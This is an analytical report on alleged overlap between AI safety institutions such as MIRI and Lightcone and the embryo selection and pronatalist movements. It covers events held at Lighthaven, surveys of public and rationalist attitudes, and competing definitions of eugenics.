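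MIRI says its technical governance team does research and analysis to help avoid catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Brewer and Barnett (2025) announced an eight-week fellowship with the team for early 2026, paying $1,200 a week. In its 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI named the team and a book as the main products of recent donations, whereas earlier donations had paid for alignment research. MIRI also asked for the freedom to try "a bunch of different weird things" without justifying each one at length. That freedom could one day extend to genetic enhancement, but these documents give no sign that it does now.

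A critic can correctly say that MIRI has worked on the genetics of intelligence, since it announced Shulman's paper on embryo selection in 2013. That paper predates both Nucleus and Herasight, and the critic would need more recent evidence to show that MIRI still does such work.

Most of the other links run through individuals, and they differ in whether the person was acting for MIRI.

| Person | Position at MIRI | Link to births or genetics | Acting for MIRI? |
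|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Research fellow at the time | Co-wrote the embryo selection paper | At least partly: MIRI announced the paper as the work of its fellow |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Former researcher | Runs the Berkeley Genomics Project | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder | Favours making people more intelligent, after a delay to AI | No, his own opinion |
| Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares | Current leaders | Sat on the panel that recommended money for Ovelle | No, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

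On his profile at Manifund, a non-profit that helps people fund projects, Benson-Tilsen describes himself as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement" and says he is trying to reduce existential risk from AGI. He is pursuing the same goal by a different method, which makes the Berkeley Genomics Project an offshoot of AI safety thinking in a fairly strict sense, even though MIRI has no part in running it.

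Yudkowsky's opinion is harder to classify, because a founder's private views may influence what an institute does. His plan requires a long delay to AI, and MIRI now works on how governments could bring one about. People with no interest in genetics want the same treaty that MIRI proposes, since anyone who thinks superintelligent AI would kill everyone has reason enough to stop it. A critic could still read the treaty as the first step in a plan for genetic enhancement, but MIRI's work would support that reading only if MIRI said that the time gained should be used to produce more intelligent people through breeding or gene editing.

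### Lightcone and Lighthaven

Much of the evidence linking AI safety to embryo technology concerns Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes it as a converted hotel that serves rationalists as a home base. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, renovated Lighthaven's seven buildings and rents them to other groups. Lightcone is close to several AI safety institutions but is not one itself, because its main work is running a website and a venue, not research.

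An organisation can be involved in an event as its host, landlord or sponsor. A host chooses the subject and the guests. A landlord rents space to a client, who makes those choices. A sponsor gives money or a discount because it wants the event to happen. Hosting and sponsoring are evidence of approval, but renting at full price may show only that the landlord wanted the income.

The rent Lightcone Infrastructure charges a client is some indication of what it thinks of that client. Its *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gives a rough price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world. Other clients help to cover the running costs. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail objected that Lightcone would let AI companies recruit staff at Lighthaven. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied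 that this was technically true but that the companies might have to pay three or four times the usual price, or more.

A booking alone is not evidence that a venue agrees with its tenants. In *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of a Guardian article, someone speaking for Lightcone wrote that it would rent to nearly anyone who paid enough, barring "some very exceptional circumstances". The same person thought it quite likely that Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, would host retreats for teams making AI more capable, though they condemned hardly any group's actions more. This is a good answer to the accusation that Lightcone agrees with its tenants, but not to the accusation that it helps people it ought to turn away. Lightcone is free to refuse a booking, whereas the University of Texas was not free to refuse the Natal Conference.

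### The Reproductive Frontiers Summit

The Berkeley Genomics Project held the first Reproductive Frontiers Summit at Lighthaven from 10 to 12 June 2025. About 100 people came. Benson-Tilsen told Undark that he wanted investors to meet companies, scientists to meet entrepreneurs, and interested parents to learn about the science. The speakers included the physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded Genomic Prediction; the legal scholar Henry Greely; and the geneticist George Church, who spoke by video. The advance programme also listed a panel of current and future parents of screened children. Hsu told the audience that historians studying the moment "when humans seized control of their own evolution as a species" would single out the meeting.

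The biologist Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, gave a talk on designer babies. He argued that embryo editing had little use against disease, since almost every couple at risk could screen their embryos instead. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders supports this, finding that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would be almost certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. One of Berry's slides read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement", and he guessed that 99 per cent of the people in the room wanted "a smarter baby" or something similar.

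Berry also suggested going abroad to transfer edited embryos, and thought a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. The month before, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that just understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Berry spoke only for himself, but his frankness is awkward for companies such as Preventive, which say they want to edit embryos solely to prevent disease.

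Participants had to follow the Chatham House Rule, which let them use what they heard but not identify who was there. Several still told Undark that Cremieux Recueil, Jordan Lasker's reported pseudonym, attended. Benson-Tilsen said he could not confirm or deny it. The project has since released videos of some talks. Without a full list of names, outsiders cannot compare the speakers with the staff of AI safety institutions, as they can for much of the Natal Conference. Among the people Undark names, only Benson-Tilsen is known to have worked at such an institution.

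In the organisers' invitation, *Attend the 2025 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 10-12* (Benson-Tilsen and Rachel Reid, 2025), Benson-Tilsen says he turned to genetics because he is pessimistic about AI alignment. He estimates that a billion dollars, spent well, would give about a 30 per cent chance of making "world-class genius babies" available within ten years to any parent who wanted one. He adds that participants don't have to share his opinion of AI.

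The next invitation, *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* (2026), was more guarded. It says that the field is for children and their families, "not for intelligence amplification, existential risk reduction, or anything about AGI", and that anyone motivated by AI risk must put the families' interests first or stay out. Yet it then repeats Benson-Tilsen's case for reprogenetics as a response to AI risk.

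These statements are compatible under his "motivational firewall", much as a doctor may have gone into medicine for the money and still put patients first. But critics are asking about motives, and the organisers have stated theirs plainly. The project's fundraising page on Manifund is titled "human intelligence amplification". By early 2026 it had raised about $106,500 from 24 donations, including one of $75,000.

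The Berkeley Genomics Project therefore hosted the summit, with no AI safety institution as a known co-organiser. Lightcone appears to have rented out the venue, since the organisers wrote in 2026 that ticket sales would help to pay for it. Neither invitation lists the rent. If Lightcone charged the preferential rate that its policy sets for events it considers good for the world, then it partly sponsored the summit. The summit also sold sponsorships to organisations, and a purchase by an AI safety institution would be far better evidence for the charge than the summit's location.

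### Manifest 2024

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Manifund and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets organised the June 2024 festival, which drew about 600 people to Lighthaven. A week later the Guardian reported that several speakers had links to eugenics and race science. The article also covered a lawsuit by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX to recover about $5 million from Lightcone and related organisations.

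Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into buying Lighthaven, and readers found other mistakes, such as a description of Manifund as a prediction market. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), written by an attendee, called the reporting "truly lamentable journalism". Several people in *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties* replied that the mistakes had become an excuse for not discussing the speakers. They were right that the two matters are separate, because an error about Lighthaven's funding doesn't change who spoke there.

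#### The speakers and the reasons for inviting them

Austin Chen, one of Manifest's three main organisers, published the names of all 57 featured speakers in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). They include Malcolm and Simone Collins, Hsu, and Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, as well as Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. Manifest therefore supports Timnit Gebru's remark about shared conferences much better than the Natal Conference does. Five people spoke at both: Anomaly, the Collinses, Robin Hanson and Razib Khan. Lasker is not among the 57, although the Guardian has called him a guest speaker. People who were not featured speakers also ran sessions.

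Chen had invited about 40 of the guests himself, and he asked critics to blame him and not his colleagues or Lighthaven. He gave a reason for each controversial choice:

- The Collinses were energetic speakers whose books he had enjoyed. He also supports pronatalism, because "the world would be better with more kids in it".
- Anomaly had impressed him with a talk on how close embryo screening was to being practical.
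- Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer whom many people on the forum consider racist, had defended prediction markets in public and helped Manifold to run a forecasting contest.
- Brian Chau, who opposes attempts to slow AI down, came to debate Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US.

Manifold's co-founder Stephen Grugett had invited Hsu and Khan.

Pronatalism and embryo screening were thus on the programme because an organiser liked them. However, Chen's stated pronatalism is ordinary rather than selective, and neither Manifold nor Manifund does AI safety research. Yudkowsky's and Soares's presence shows that two people from MIRI were willing to appear on a list with the Collinses. It would be stronger evidence if either had spoken about embryos or birth rates, but Chen's list doesn't give the subjects of their talks.

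#### The dispute among those who went, and those who didn't

The most detailed criticism was *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), published by an attendee under a pseudonym. The attendee had spent about ten days at Lighthaven for Manifest and the two events before it, a summer camp and a gathering of bloggers called LessOnline. They counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest whom they classed under eugenics or "human biodiversity", a euphemism for claims about inherited racial differences. They wrote that these guests had drawn others who came mainly for such topics and who tested strangers' reactions. The attendee still enjoyed the events and would probably go again, but wanted effective altruists to keep more distance from rationalists.

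Saul Munn, one of the organisers, thought the Guardian article was a hit piece with some fair criticism in it, and found the attendee's version much more coherent. Another organiser sympathised with the post but defended the individual invitations, writing that embryo selection has nothing to do with race or coercion. That is mostly correct about what couples buy, but it is less convincing about the weekend, when, if the attendee is right, the people interested in embryos and the people interested in race were often in the same conversations. Chen regretted only that he had not invited more guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and gave as examples Katja Grace and Joe Carlsmith, who both write about AI risk.

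One member of the forum, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, stays away from Manifest for this reason and did not want to help "balance out" the others. A volunteer said they would not have gone if they had known that scientific racism was an acceptable topic there. A black attendee nearly stayed at home because of Hanania but went anyway and found many of the provocative guests friendly, though they thought it perfectly reasonable for others to distrust those guests. Elmore said she met no racism, but allowed that the racists might not have sought her out. She valued the chance to argue for a pause in AI to people who leaned towards Chau's side. The event had hundreds of sessions, so all these accounts can be accurate.

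The defenders mainly argued that prediction markets need people who disagree, so their organisers should not screen guests for acceptable opinions. Ben Stewart, another forum member, replied that openness didn't explain this particular guest list. He said that actuaries, statisticians and safety engineers have at least as much to do with forecasting as a pronatalist couple, but Manifest had drawn little on those fields. He concluded that some of the organisers had a taste for provocative people.

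I̶t̶ is a good test, because a policy of openness should produce odd guests of every kind.

#### Lightcone's part in it

Lightcone rented its Lighthaven venue to Manifest and did not sponsor the festival. Habryka described Manifest as a "paying client of Lighthaven", and Lightcone made a profit on the booking even after counting its staff's time. Manifest's organisers had stressed to Lightcone that limits on attendance would be very costly to them. Chen wrote that the festival's money came from ticket sales and corporate sponsors, and that no effective altruist funder had contributed.

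Lightcone, Manifest's landlord, also promoted the festival together with LessOnline and the summer camp, and one forum member came away thinking that the LessWrong team was deeply involved in all three. Habryka accepted that outsiders could easily get that impression, and said that his team had collaborated with the organisers "a bunch". Lightcone's representative also wrote that Manifest was great overall and worth subsidising, which endorses the festival but not necessarily every guest.

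Lightcone ran LessOnline itself, so it can't attribute its speaker invitations there to a client. That makes LessOnline's guest list a better starting point than Manifest's for holding Lightcone responsible. The attendee's figure of eight covers both events, with no separate count for LessOnline.

### How the choice of institutions changes the answer

Two accurate accounts could give readers opposite impressions of AI safety if one started from Lighthaven and the other from the thirteen institutions. Overlap is easy to find at Lighthaven. Within about a year, two MIRI leaders appeared there on a programme with embryo-screening executives, and a former MIRI researcher brought the embryo editors together. MIRI is also one of the thirteen institutions, and its own recent publications concern treaties and computing power.

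MIRI may be unusual because it shares a founder with LessWrong and its staff have mixed socially with the rationalist community for years. A government institute or a university centre recruits more widely and answers to people outside that circle. Location alone doesn't set MIRI apart, since the Center for Human-Compatible AI is also in Berkeley. But until someone has examined the other twelve institutions, it is only a reasonable guess that they differ from MIRI, which is too little for critics to extend the findings about MIRI to them or for defenders to cite them as counterexamples.

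The definition excludes Lightcone from the sample, but a critic could fairly object that Lightcone runs LessWrong, which published much of the early thinking about AI risk, so leaving it out understates the overlap. If Lightcone were included, its choice of guests for LessOnline and the rent it collects would count as institutional conduct. That would strengthen the case for overlap, though the evidence would still concern events and not research.

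Benson-Tilsen's career also cannot show by itself whether MIRI steers people towards genetics. He is well known because he went from AI safety to embryo editing, which is what journalists were looking for. One would also need to know what MIRI's other former employees did next. If he were the only one of 50 to take up reprogenetics, his career would be weak evidence of steering, but if ten of the 50 had done so, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

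## Surveys of the public and of the rationalist and effective altruist communities

Most Americans approve of screening embryos for disease, so a rationalist's approval of it is poor evidence of an unusual worldview. Far fewer Americans approve of screening for intelligence, and on this question rationalists do seem to differ from the public, although the best evidence dates from 2016. Most Americans are now concerned about falling birth rates, and no survey shows that rationalists or effective altruists are more concerned than other people.

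### Disease and traits

*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,435 American adults who matched the population by gender, age and race. The respondents first watched an explanation of the technology, read sample reports on two embryos and took a short comprehension test. Overall, 72 per cent approved of people using polygenic screening and 11 per cent disapproved.

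Approval depended heavily on what the parents were selecting for. It was 77 per cent for physical illnesses and 72 per cent for psychiatric ones, but only 36 per cent for behavioural traits and 30 per cent for physical traits such as height. Intelligence was the most widely accepted behavioural trait, but only 37 per cent approved of screening for it, while 23 per cent were uncertain and about 40 per cent disapproved. Because 57 per cent of the sample called themselves liberal, it probably contained too few of the religious conservatives who object to IVF itself.

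If they were already having IVF, 82 per cent of respondents would be at least slightly interested in embryo screening, but only 30 per cent would probably or definitely consider having IVF for that purpose. Those with any interest would pay a median of $1,000, less than a third of what Genomic Prediction charged in 2025 and about a ninth of Nucleus's price.

### Moral acceptance and willingness to use

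Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), writing in Science, asked about a use unrelated to disease. In January 2022 they surveyed a representative sample of 6,823 American adults, randomly assigning each person to answer questions about one of three services: polygenic screening, gene editing, or a course to prepare a child for the SAT, a college admissions test. One question was whether the service was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. For the two genetic services, the question covered both "medical and nonmedical traits".

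The other question was how likely respondents would be to use the service to get a child into one of the country's top 100 colleges. They were to assume that the service was free and safe, that it would raise the child's chance of admission from 3 to 5 per cent, and, if it was genetic, that they were already having IVF.

| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of use | Share more than 50% likely to use it |
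|---|---|---|---|
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Polygenic screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |

The first column combines people who found the service acceptable with people who did not see it as a moral issue. For screening, the first column is 20 points higher than the last, so many people who have no moral objection to screening embryos for educational success would probably not do it themselves. Their reluctance may be practical, since two percentage points is a small gain.

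Willingness also depends on what other people do. Respondents who read that nine in ten parents used screening rated their own likelihood of using it five points higher, on average, than those who read that one in ten did. Meyer and colleagues point out that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but over 60 per cent supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF birth.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, partly funded this study and also funds much AI safety research. But the article warns that embryo screening could widen inequality because educated parents are more interested in it, and it calls for the Federal Trade Commission to police what screening companies tell their customers.

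Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans say they would use polygenic screening if they were already undergoing IVF. This figure describes members of the public imagining themselves as patients, and the article does not name the survey. The article also wrongly attributes the Science study's result to IVF patients, reporting that 43 per cent of "all IVF participants" would use screening to get a child into an elite university. The 43 per cent is the average likelihood that ordinary adults gave, as shown in the table above. Actual patients, who have paid for IVF and may have only two embryos, could answer quite differently.

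### How firm these opinions are

The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes two other American surveys. In one, 68 per cent of 1,457 people thought screening for either a disease or a trait such as IQ should be permissible. In the other, 53 per cent of 633 people thought screening was ethical and 37 per cent were neutral. According to the review, these answers may be first reactions to a general idea rather than considered judgements.

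Furrer and colleagues tested this on a second, smaller sample of 192 people. Half rated 13 possible concerns about screening before giving their opinion of it, and half did so afterwards. Those who rated the concerns first approved less and were more uncertain, but only slightly more of them disapproved. In the main survey, respondents' chief concerns were false expectations, eugenics and stigma. Many Americans therefore seem to share the critics' worry about eugenics but still think parents should be free to screen.

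Clinicians are more sceptical than the public. Furrer and colleagues describe a divide between the public and health care professionals, which fits the professional societies' advice against the practice. But committees write that advice, so it doesn't show how many fertility doctors agree.

### Birth rates

In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults what impact it would have on the country "if fewer people chose to have children in the future". Fifty-three per cent said negative, 26 per cent neither positive nor negative, and 20 per cent positive. The negative share was up from 47 per cent in May 2024, and it rose among both men and women and in both main parties. In 2025, 59 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women said the impact would be negative. But 56 per cent of adults told Pew that the federal government should have no role in encouraging people to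 have more children.

A poll from the same period has the opposite headline. Population Connection's *Americans Want Small Families, Aren’t Concerned About Declining Birth Rates* draws on a survey of 1,418 adults in October 2024. The group, which campaigns against population growth, commissioned the poll to find out whether "baby bust" worries were prevalent. Its result conflicts less with Pew's than it seems to, because someone can think fewer births would be bad for the country without worrying about it.

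Half the country believes falling birth rates are harmful, so that belief can't distinguish a Silicon Valley sect, though Elon Musk sounds much more alarmed than the typical Pew respondent. Selective pronatalism might be rarer, but Pew's question can't measure it, because someone who wants every family to have more children gives the same answer as Malcolm Collins, who wants the elite to have more.

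### The rationalist surveys

The LessWrong community has run a census of its members in most years since 2009. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* is the most useful here, though it is a decade old. It covers readers of LessWrong and related sites, about 1,600 of whom answered questions on genetically modifying children. The survey had separate questions about disease, "improvement" and cosmetic changes, so the answers can be roughly compared with the public's.

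| Approve of other people doing it | For disease | For intelligence or improvement | For appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public, embryo screening (Furrer and colleagues) | 77% | 37% | 30% |
| Rationalists, genetic modification (2016 survey) | 91% | 74% | 35% |

The rationalists' figures combine "positive" and "mostly positive" opinions, and the public's figure for appearance covers physical traits in general. The two groups are close on appearance and not very far apart on disease, but rationalist support for improvement is twice as high as the public's. If rationalists liked all genetic technology, they would also have been keener than the public on choosing eye colour. The result fits the critics' claim that these communities place an unusual value on intelligence.

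Differences in wording affect the size of the gap in both directions. The public is less comfortable with editing than with screening, so asking both groups about editing would probably have widened the gap. However, the 2016 survey gave lower schizophrenia risk, alongside higher intelligence, as an example of improvement, and many people would call lowering schizophrenia risk disease prevention. The survey's analyst pointed out this problem.

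The gap is also large when people consider their own children. In 2016, 68 per cent of rationalists were willing to have a child modified for improvement. Only 28 per cent of the adults in the Science study thought they were more likely than not to use gene editing to give a child a better chance at college. Some of the difference must come from the questions, because the Science study specified a gain of two percentage points, while the rationalists could imagine an improvement of any size.

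Rationalists are also mostly young and well educated, and such people tend to be more favourable. In the Science study, 46 per cent of graduates had no moral objection to gene editing, compared with 39 per cent of everyone else. Respondents under 35 put their likelihood of using it at 41 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the whole sample. These seven-point differences are too small to explain a gap of nearly 40 points, so the rationalist community of 2016 was probably unusual even compared with other young graduates.

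Support for selecting embryos on intelligence is still a poor way to identify a rationalist. If 37 per cent of American adults approve of it, that is nearly 100 million people, almost none of whom have answered a LessWrong census.

Later censuses are smaller and less informative. *2022 Survey Results* covers 186 people. Of those who answered the question about children, 83 per cent had none. Asked whether they wanted more, 33 per cent said yes, 41 per cent said no and the rest were uncertain. Their childlessness means little because most respondents were young, but these answers do not look like those of a movement that thinks it has a duty to have children. However, the question concerned their own plans, and people can worry about the national birth rate without wanting a baby. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) devotes none of its first dozen sections, which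 run from population and demographics to adjacent communities, to genetics, though a question on it could appear under another heading.

### Whether concern about AI goes with support for selection

Unusual views on genetics within the community are not enough to support the critics' argument, which would be stronger if the people most worried about AI were also the most supportive of genetic enhancement. The 2016 analysis doesn't show whether they were, but its totals limit how closely the two views could be connected.

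Respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI came third with 17 per cent, behind engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Even if everyone who chose AI was willing to have a child genetically improved, about 61 per cent of the other respondents must have been willing too for the overall figure to reach 68 per cent. Most of the support therefore came from people who did not choose AI. Support among those who chose AI could also have been lower, and some who chose pandemics may have been very worried about AI as well.

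Astral Codex Ten's reader survey is large enough for a much better test. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took the survey and about 5,500 let Scott Alexander publish their answers, with a few questions removed to protect their anonymity. If the questionnaire covered both AI risk and genetic selection, anyone could check whether the half of those readers more worried about AI views genetic selection differently from the other half. A difference of about three percentage points would be larger than chance alone usually produces. The results Alexander highlights cover neither subject.

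The survey shows that online comments can misrepresent a community's views. Comments under Alexander's articles on crime had given him the impression that nearly all his readers wanted harsh punishment, but 86 per cent of respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence. Forum threads about "superbabies" could be just as misleading about how many effective altruists or rationalists like the idea.

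Effective altruists answer more surveys about causes than about children. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reported on two questionnaires that AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, gave to a total of about 375 alignment researchers and effective altruists. AE Studio asked the effective altruists how promising they found each cause, whereas the 2020 Effective Altruism Survey asked how much of a priority each should be. In the discussion under the post, Berg and coauthors described the effective altruists in their sample as lukewarm about longtermism. If that is typical, critics can't assume that an effective altruist accepts longtermism, the philosophy that is supposed to connect AI safety with pronatalism. Questions about causes can identify the respondents who care most about AI, but testing whether concern about AI is linked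 to pronatalism would require a question about births or genetics in the same survey.

### A survey that would answer the question

All these community surveys share two weaknesses. People choose to take them, so the most committed readers are probably overrepresented, and most respondents do not work in AI safety. In the 2022 census, only 18 per cent gave AI as their profession, and that figure includes people who build AI as well as any who study its dangers.

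No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers about embryo selection or birth rates, although a longer questionnaire may have included such a question. A survey would not be hard to run, because the researchers are few enough to invite individually, starting with the staff of the thirteen institutions in the sample above. It should repeat, word for word, the questions that Pew and the two teams studying embryo screening put to the public, and ask separately about disease and intelligence, and about approval and personal use. It should also include a new question about whether it matters which people have more children.

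Getting enough replies would be the main difficulty. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports an earlier questionnaire with 44 responses, about 38 per cent of the people invited, and its author warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. If half of those 44 had favoured selecting embryos for intelligence, the share among everyone invited could have been from 19 to 81 per cent. Questions about eugenics would put off even more people, so it would help to include those questions in a longer anonymous survey on other subjects.

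Safety researchers will probably be more favourable than the average American simply because they are younger and have more degrees, so a better comparison would be with AI researchers of similar age and education who do not work on safety. If both groups gave the same answers, the enthusiasm would be common to the technology industry in general. If the safety researchers were much keener, those who belong to the rationalist community should then be compared with those who don't, because the community could account for the difference without any influence from the work itself.

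## Whether these projects are eugenics, and whether they descend from it

Many of the Americans who approve of embryo screening also worry about eugenics. Their worry could be that screening fits a definition of eugenics, or that it grew out of the old eugenics movement through people, money or organisations. Either can be true without the other. A government that had never heard of Galton would be practising eugenics if it began sterilising people it considered stupid. A society founded to promote eugenics can change its name and purpose while keeping its members and money.

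### Rival definitions

Galton called eugenics "the science of improving stock". HOPE not hate's *The Superbaby Factory*, an investigation of an embryo company, also quotes his wish to help "the more suitable races or strains of blood" prevail over the others. He wanted to improve a population by changing who had children.

Many people now use "eugenics" only for coercion. In an email quoted in HOPE not hate's *Breed or Die*, Malcolm Collins says the term means that a government or social group is trying "to force genetic choices on an entire population". This definition is too narrow, because it excludes the Fitter Family contests, which families entered voluntarily, and the mostly voluntary measures Galton proposed in 1904. Read literally, it would not even cover Indiana's sterilisation law, which applied only to people the state considered unfit.

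By contrast, the bioethicists Daphne Martschenko and Julia Brown use the term "free market eugenics" in The Hastings Center's *More and "Better" Babies* for eugenics that works through consumer demand instead of state coercion. They compare it to the Better Babies contests at American state fairs. Mary DeGarmo, a former schoolteacher, started the first contest in Louisiana in 1908 because infant mortality alarmed her and she hoped prizes would encourage parents to take better care of their children. But the contests admitted only white children, and eugenicists soon used them to promote racial purity and urged the winners' parents to have more babies. Martschenko and Brown think a 1913 advertisement for "Better Babies" sounds much like Nucleus's slogans. The slogans are similar, but the contests were eugenic because they selected by race and were used to encourage the winners' parents to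 have more children. Nucleus ranks the embryos of any couple who can pay, and does not tell couples with high scores to have larger families.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev proposes that a project counts as eugenics only if it is concerned with the future genetic stock and advocates restricting reproduction, by stigma or by force, among people it considers genetically inferior. Galton's proposals meet both conditions, since he wanted social disapproval of unsuitable marriages. The Better Babies contests probably don't, because praising some families does not amount to discouraging others. Gusev's test therefore covers the part of the old movement that did the most harm, but it excludes much of what historians call positive eugenics.

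### Anomaly's defence of the word

Jonathan Anomaly, now at Herasight, accepted the label "eugenics" when he was a lecturer at Duke University. In *Defending eugenics*, Anomaly (2018) defines it as "any attempt to harness the power of reproduction" to produce people with traits that enable them to thrive. He wants to "reclaim the spirit" of Galton and Darwin without their followers' racism, and says that defending eugenics does not commit him to state coercion.

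He starts from studies in which people with higher IQs, more education or higher incomes have fewer children. He calls this a collective action problem, in which each couple has good reasons to stop at one child or none, but future people will be worse off if enough talented couples do so. He suggests that career women who keep cats instead of having children may be showing "pathological altruism". The premise about birth rates is now doubtful, at least for education. The sociologist Karen Guzzo told NPR, in Michigan Public's *They say they want Americans to have more babies* (2025), that American women with degrees were less likely to have children in the 1980s and 1990s but that this is "not really the case anymore", though they do have them later.

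Anomaly then discusses Buck v. Bell, the 1927 case in which the Supreme Court approved Carrie Buck's sterilisation. He calls the evidence flimsy and grants that the language may seem callous, but thinks that "the moral foundations of the decision are defensible". He reads the court as holding that a state may restrict someone's liberty to prevent serious harm to others, as it does when it requires vaccination. He concludes that people who rejected eugenics after the war mostly disagreed with its factual assumptions rather than its principles.

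Most of the policies Anomaly then discusses are mild, such as free contraception and publicly funded genetic counselling. He also considers licensing parents, with "fines or other costs" for those who have children without a licence. He writes that the most compelling reason for licensing, though not a decisive one, is that traits such as impulse control and intelligence are partly genetic. He worries about corrupt officials and black markets, warns that legal mandates are often more dangerous and less effective than voluntary choice, and concedes at the end that he may be wrong about any of these measures. These reservations are mostly about whether a state could run such a scheme competently and legitimately. They leave heredity as a possible ground for refusing someone permission to have a child, and that position goes well beyond the liberal eugenics of Nicholas Agar, whom Anomaly cites.

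In November 2018, the Australian Critical Race and Whiteness Studies Association complained to the journal's editors in *PETITION* (2018) that Anomaly was normalising a practice with a long history of punishing racialised people. Other critics called for his university to dismiss him. The philosopher Robert Wilson wrote a rebuttal, and six authors, including Anomaly, Agar and Peter Singer, replied to Wilson.

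Veit, Anomaly and colleagues argue in *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?* (2021) that anyone who accepts prenatal testing, or who thinks a woman may consider genes when she chooses a sperm donor, is already a eugenicist. They compare choosing an embryo without a serious cognitive disability to avoiding alcohol during pregnancy. They also cite the historian Daniel Kevles, who counts a policy as eugenic if it affects the gene pool, whatever its purpose. They mainly object to people using the label as a substitute for an argument, by inferring that a practice must be wrong because it is eugenic.

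That inference fails under so broad a definition, but so does any inference in the other direction. If a woman who avoids a donor with Huntington's disease is a eugenicist, then calling Herasight eugenic doesn't show what, if anything, it has in common with Indiana's legislators. Wilson (2021), in *Eugenics offended*, objected that Veit and colleagues use the word in several conflicting senses and never clearly answer the question in their title. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Bioethics has Always Been Eugenic* (2021) concluded that academic bioethics makes both the talk and the practice of eugenics seem normal. Arguing that nearly everyone is a eugenicist could well have that effect, even if the aim was only to make the word less inflammatory.

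### The disability objection

Disability advocates have warned since prenatal screening began that screening requires a biological standard for a "good life", and that such a standard devalues the lives of disabled people. A geneticist relays this warning in Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*. The objection doesn't depend on what any company intends or on whether its scores work.

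One of Veit's co-authors has type 1 diabetes. The reply points out that a world with no new cases would leave him with fewer people who share his condition and less research into treating it, yet he still sees the value of preventing the disease. That fairly answers the claim that all prevention insults people who already have a condition. But a drug that prevented diabetes would benefit a particular child, whereas embryo screening prevents it by replacing one possible child with another. Disability advocates object to that replacement, so an example about public health doesn't fully answer them.

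Gusev gives the better example of couples who have decided against having children because they fear passing on a disorder. If screening lowers the risk enough for them to go ahead, people who regarded themselves as unfit to be parents will have more children, which is the reverse of what the old eugenicists wanted. This doesn't address the embryos the couples reject, but it shows that a test used to screen out conditions can also allow more people to become parents.

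The disability objection applies most directly to Orchid, which calculates only health risks, as Michigan Public (2026) reported in May. It applies less to choosing between two embryos with predicted IQs of 103 and 108. The objection is therefore a poor argument against IQ screening in particular, because it counts at least as heavily against health screening, which most Americans accept.

### The definitions applied to five cases

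The table uses Galton's definition of eugenics, read here as the aim of improving a population by influencing who reproduces. "First part only" means a project concerns the genetic stock but is not known to advocate restricting anyone's reproduction.

| Case | Galton | Coercion only | Free market eugenics | Gusev's test | Anomaly (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natal Conference | Partly: its organiser's aims, but not those of every speaker | No | Only the embryo companies that attended | First part only, for the organiser | Partly, for the same reason |
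| Malcolm and Simone Collins | Yes | No | Yes | First part only | Yes |
| Disease-only screening | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| IQ screening by a couple | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berkeley Genomics Project | Partly: it wants a more intelligent population, but not by changing who has children | No | Yes | First part only | Yes |

None of the five cases is eugenics under the coercion-only definition, and all five are at least partly eugenics under Anomaly's, so neither definition helps much in telling them apart. A critic who uses a broad definition to call a practice eugenics, then condemns it by citing the history of forced sterilisation, has switched definitions. Defenders do the reverse when they treat the absence of coercion as proof that a plan doesn't resemble Galton's.

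None of the five definitions separates disease screening from IQ screening, although the public approves of disease screening about twice as often. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer does separate them in *The New Eugenics Companies*. He applies the label "eugenics" to the whole industry, but treats tests for single-gene disorders as relatively uncontroversial and grants that nearly everyone would rather not have diabetes. He sees no such agreement about intelligence, and asks why the companies' supporters never want people to be as honest or as loving as possible. That difference is a good reason to treat the two products differently, but the disagreement about intelligence is about values and would remain if everyone dropped the word "eugenics".

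#### The Natal Conference

Kevin Dolan's statements are the main reason to count the conference as eugenics under Galton's definition. In a podcast episode found by NPR's reporter, he said that anyone who wants to "rehabilitate hierarchies of nature" should begin with the family, which "brings us back to where we started with selective breeding". He was reviewing a book by the far-right writer Costin Alamariu, so some of this may be summary, but he called the book "fantastic". According to Michigan Public, he has also described the conference as a place where like-minded people could begin to breed an "aristocratic class".

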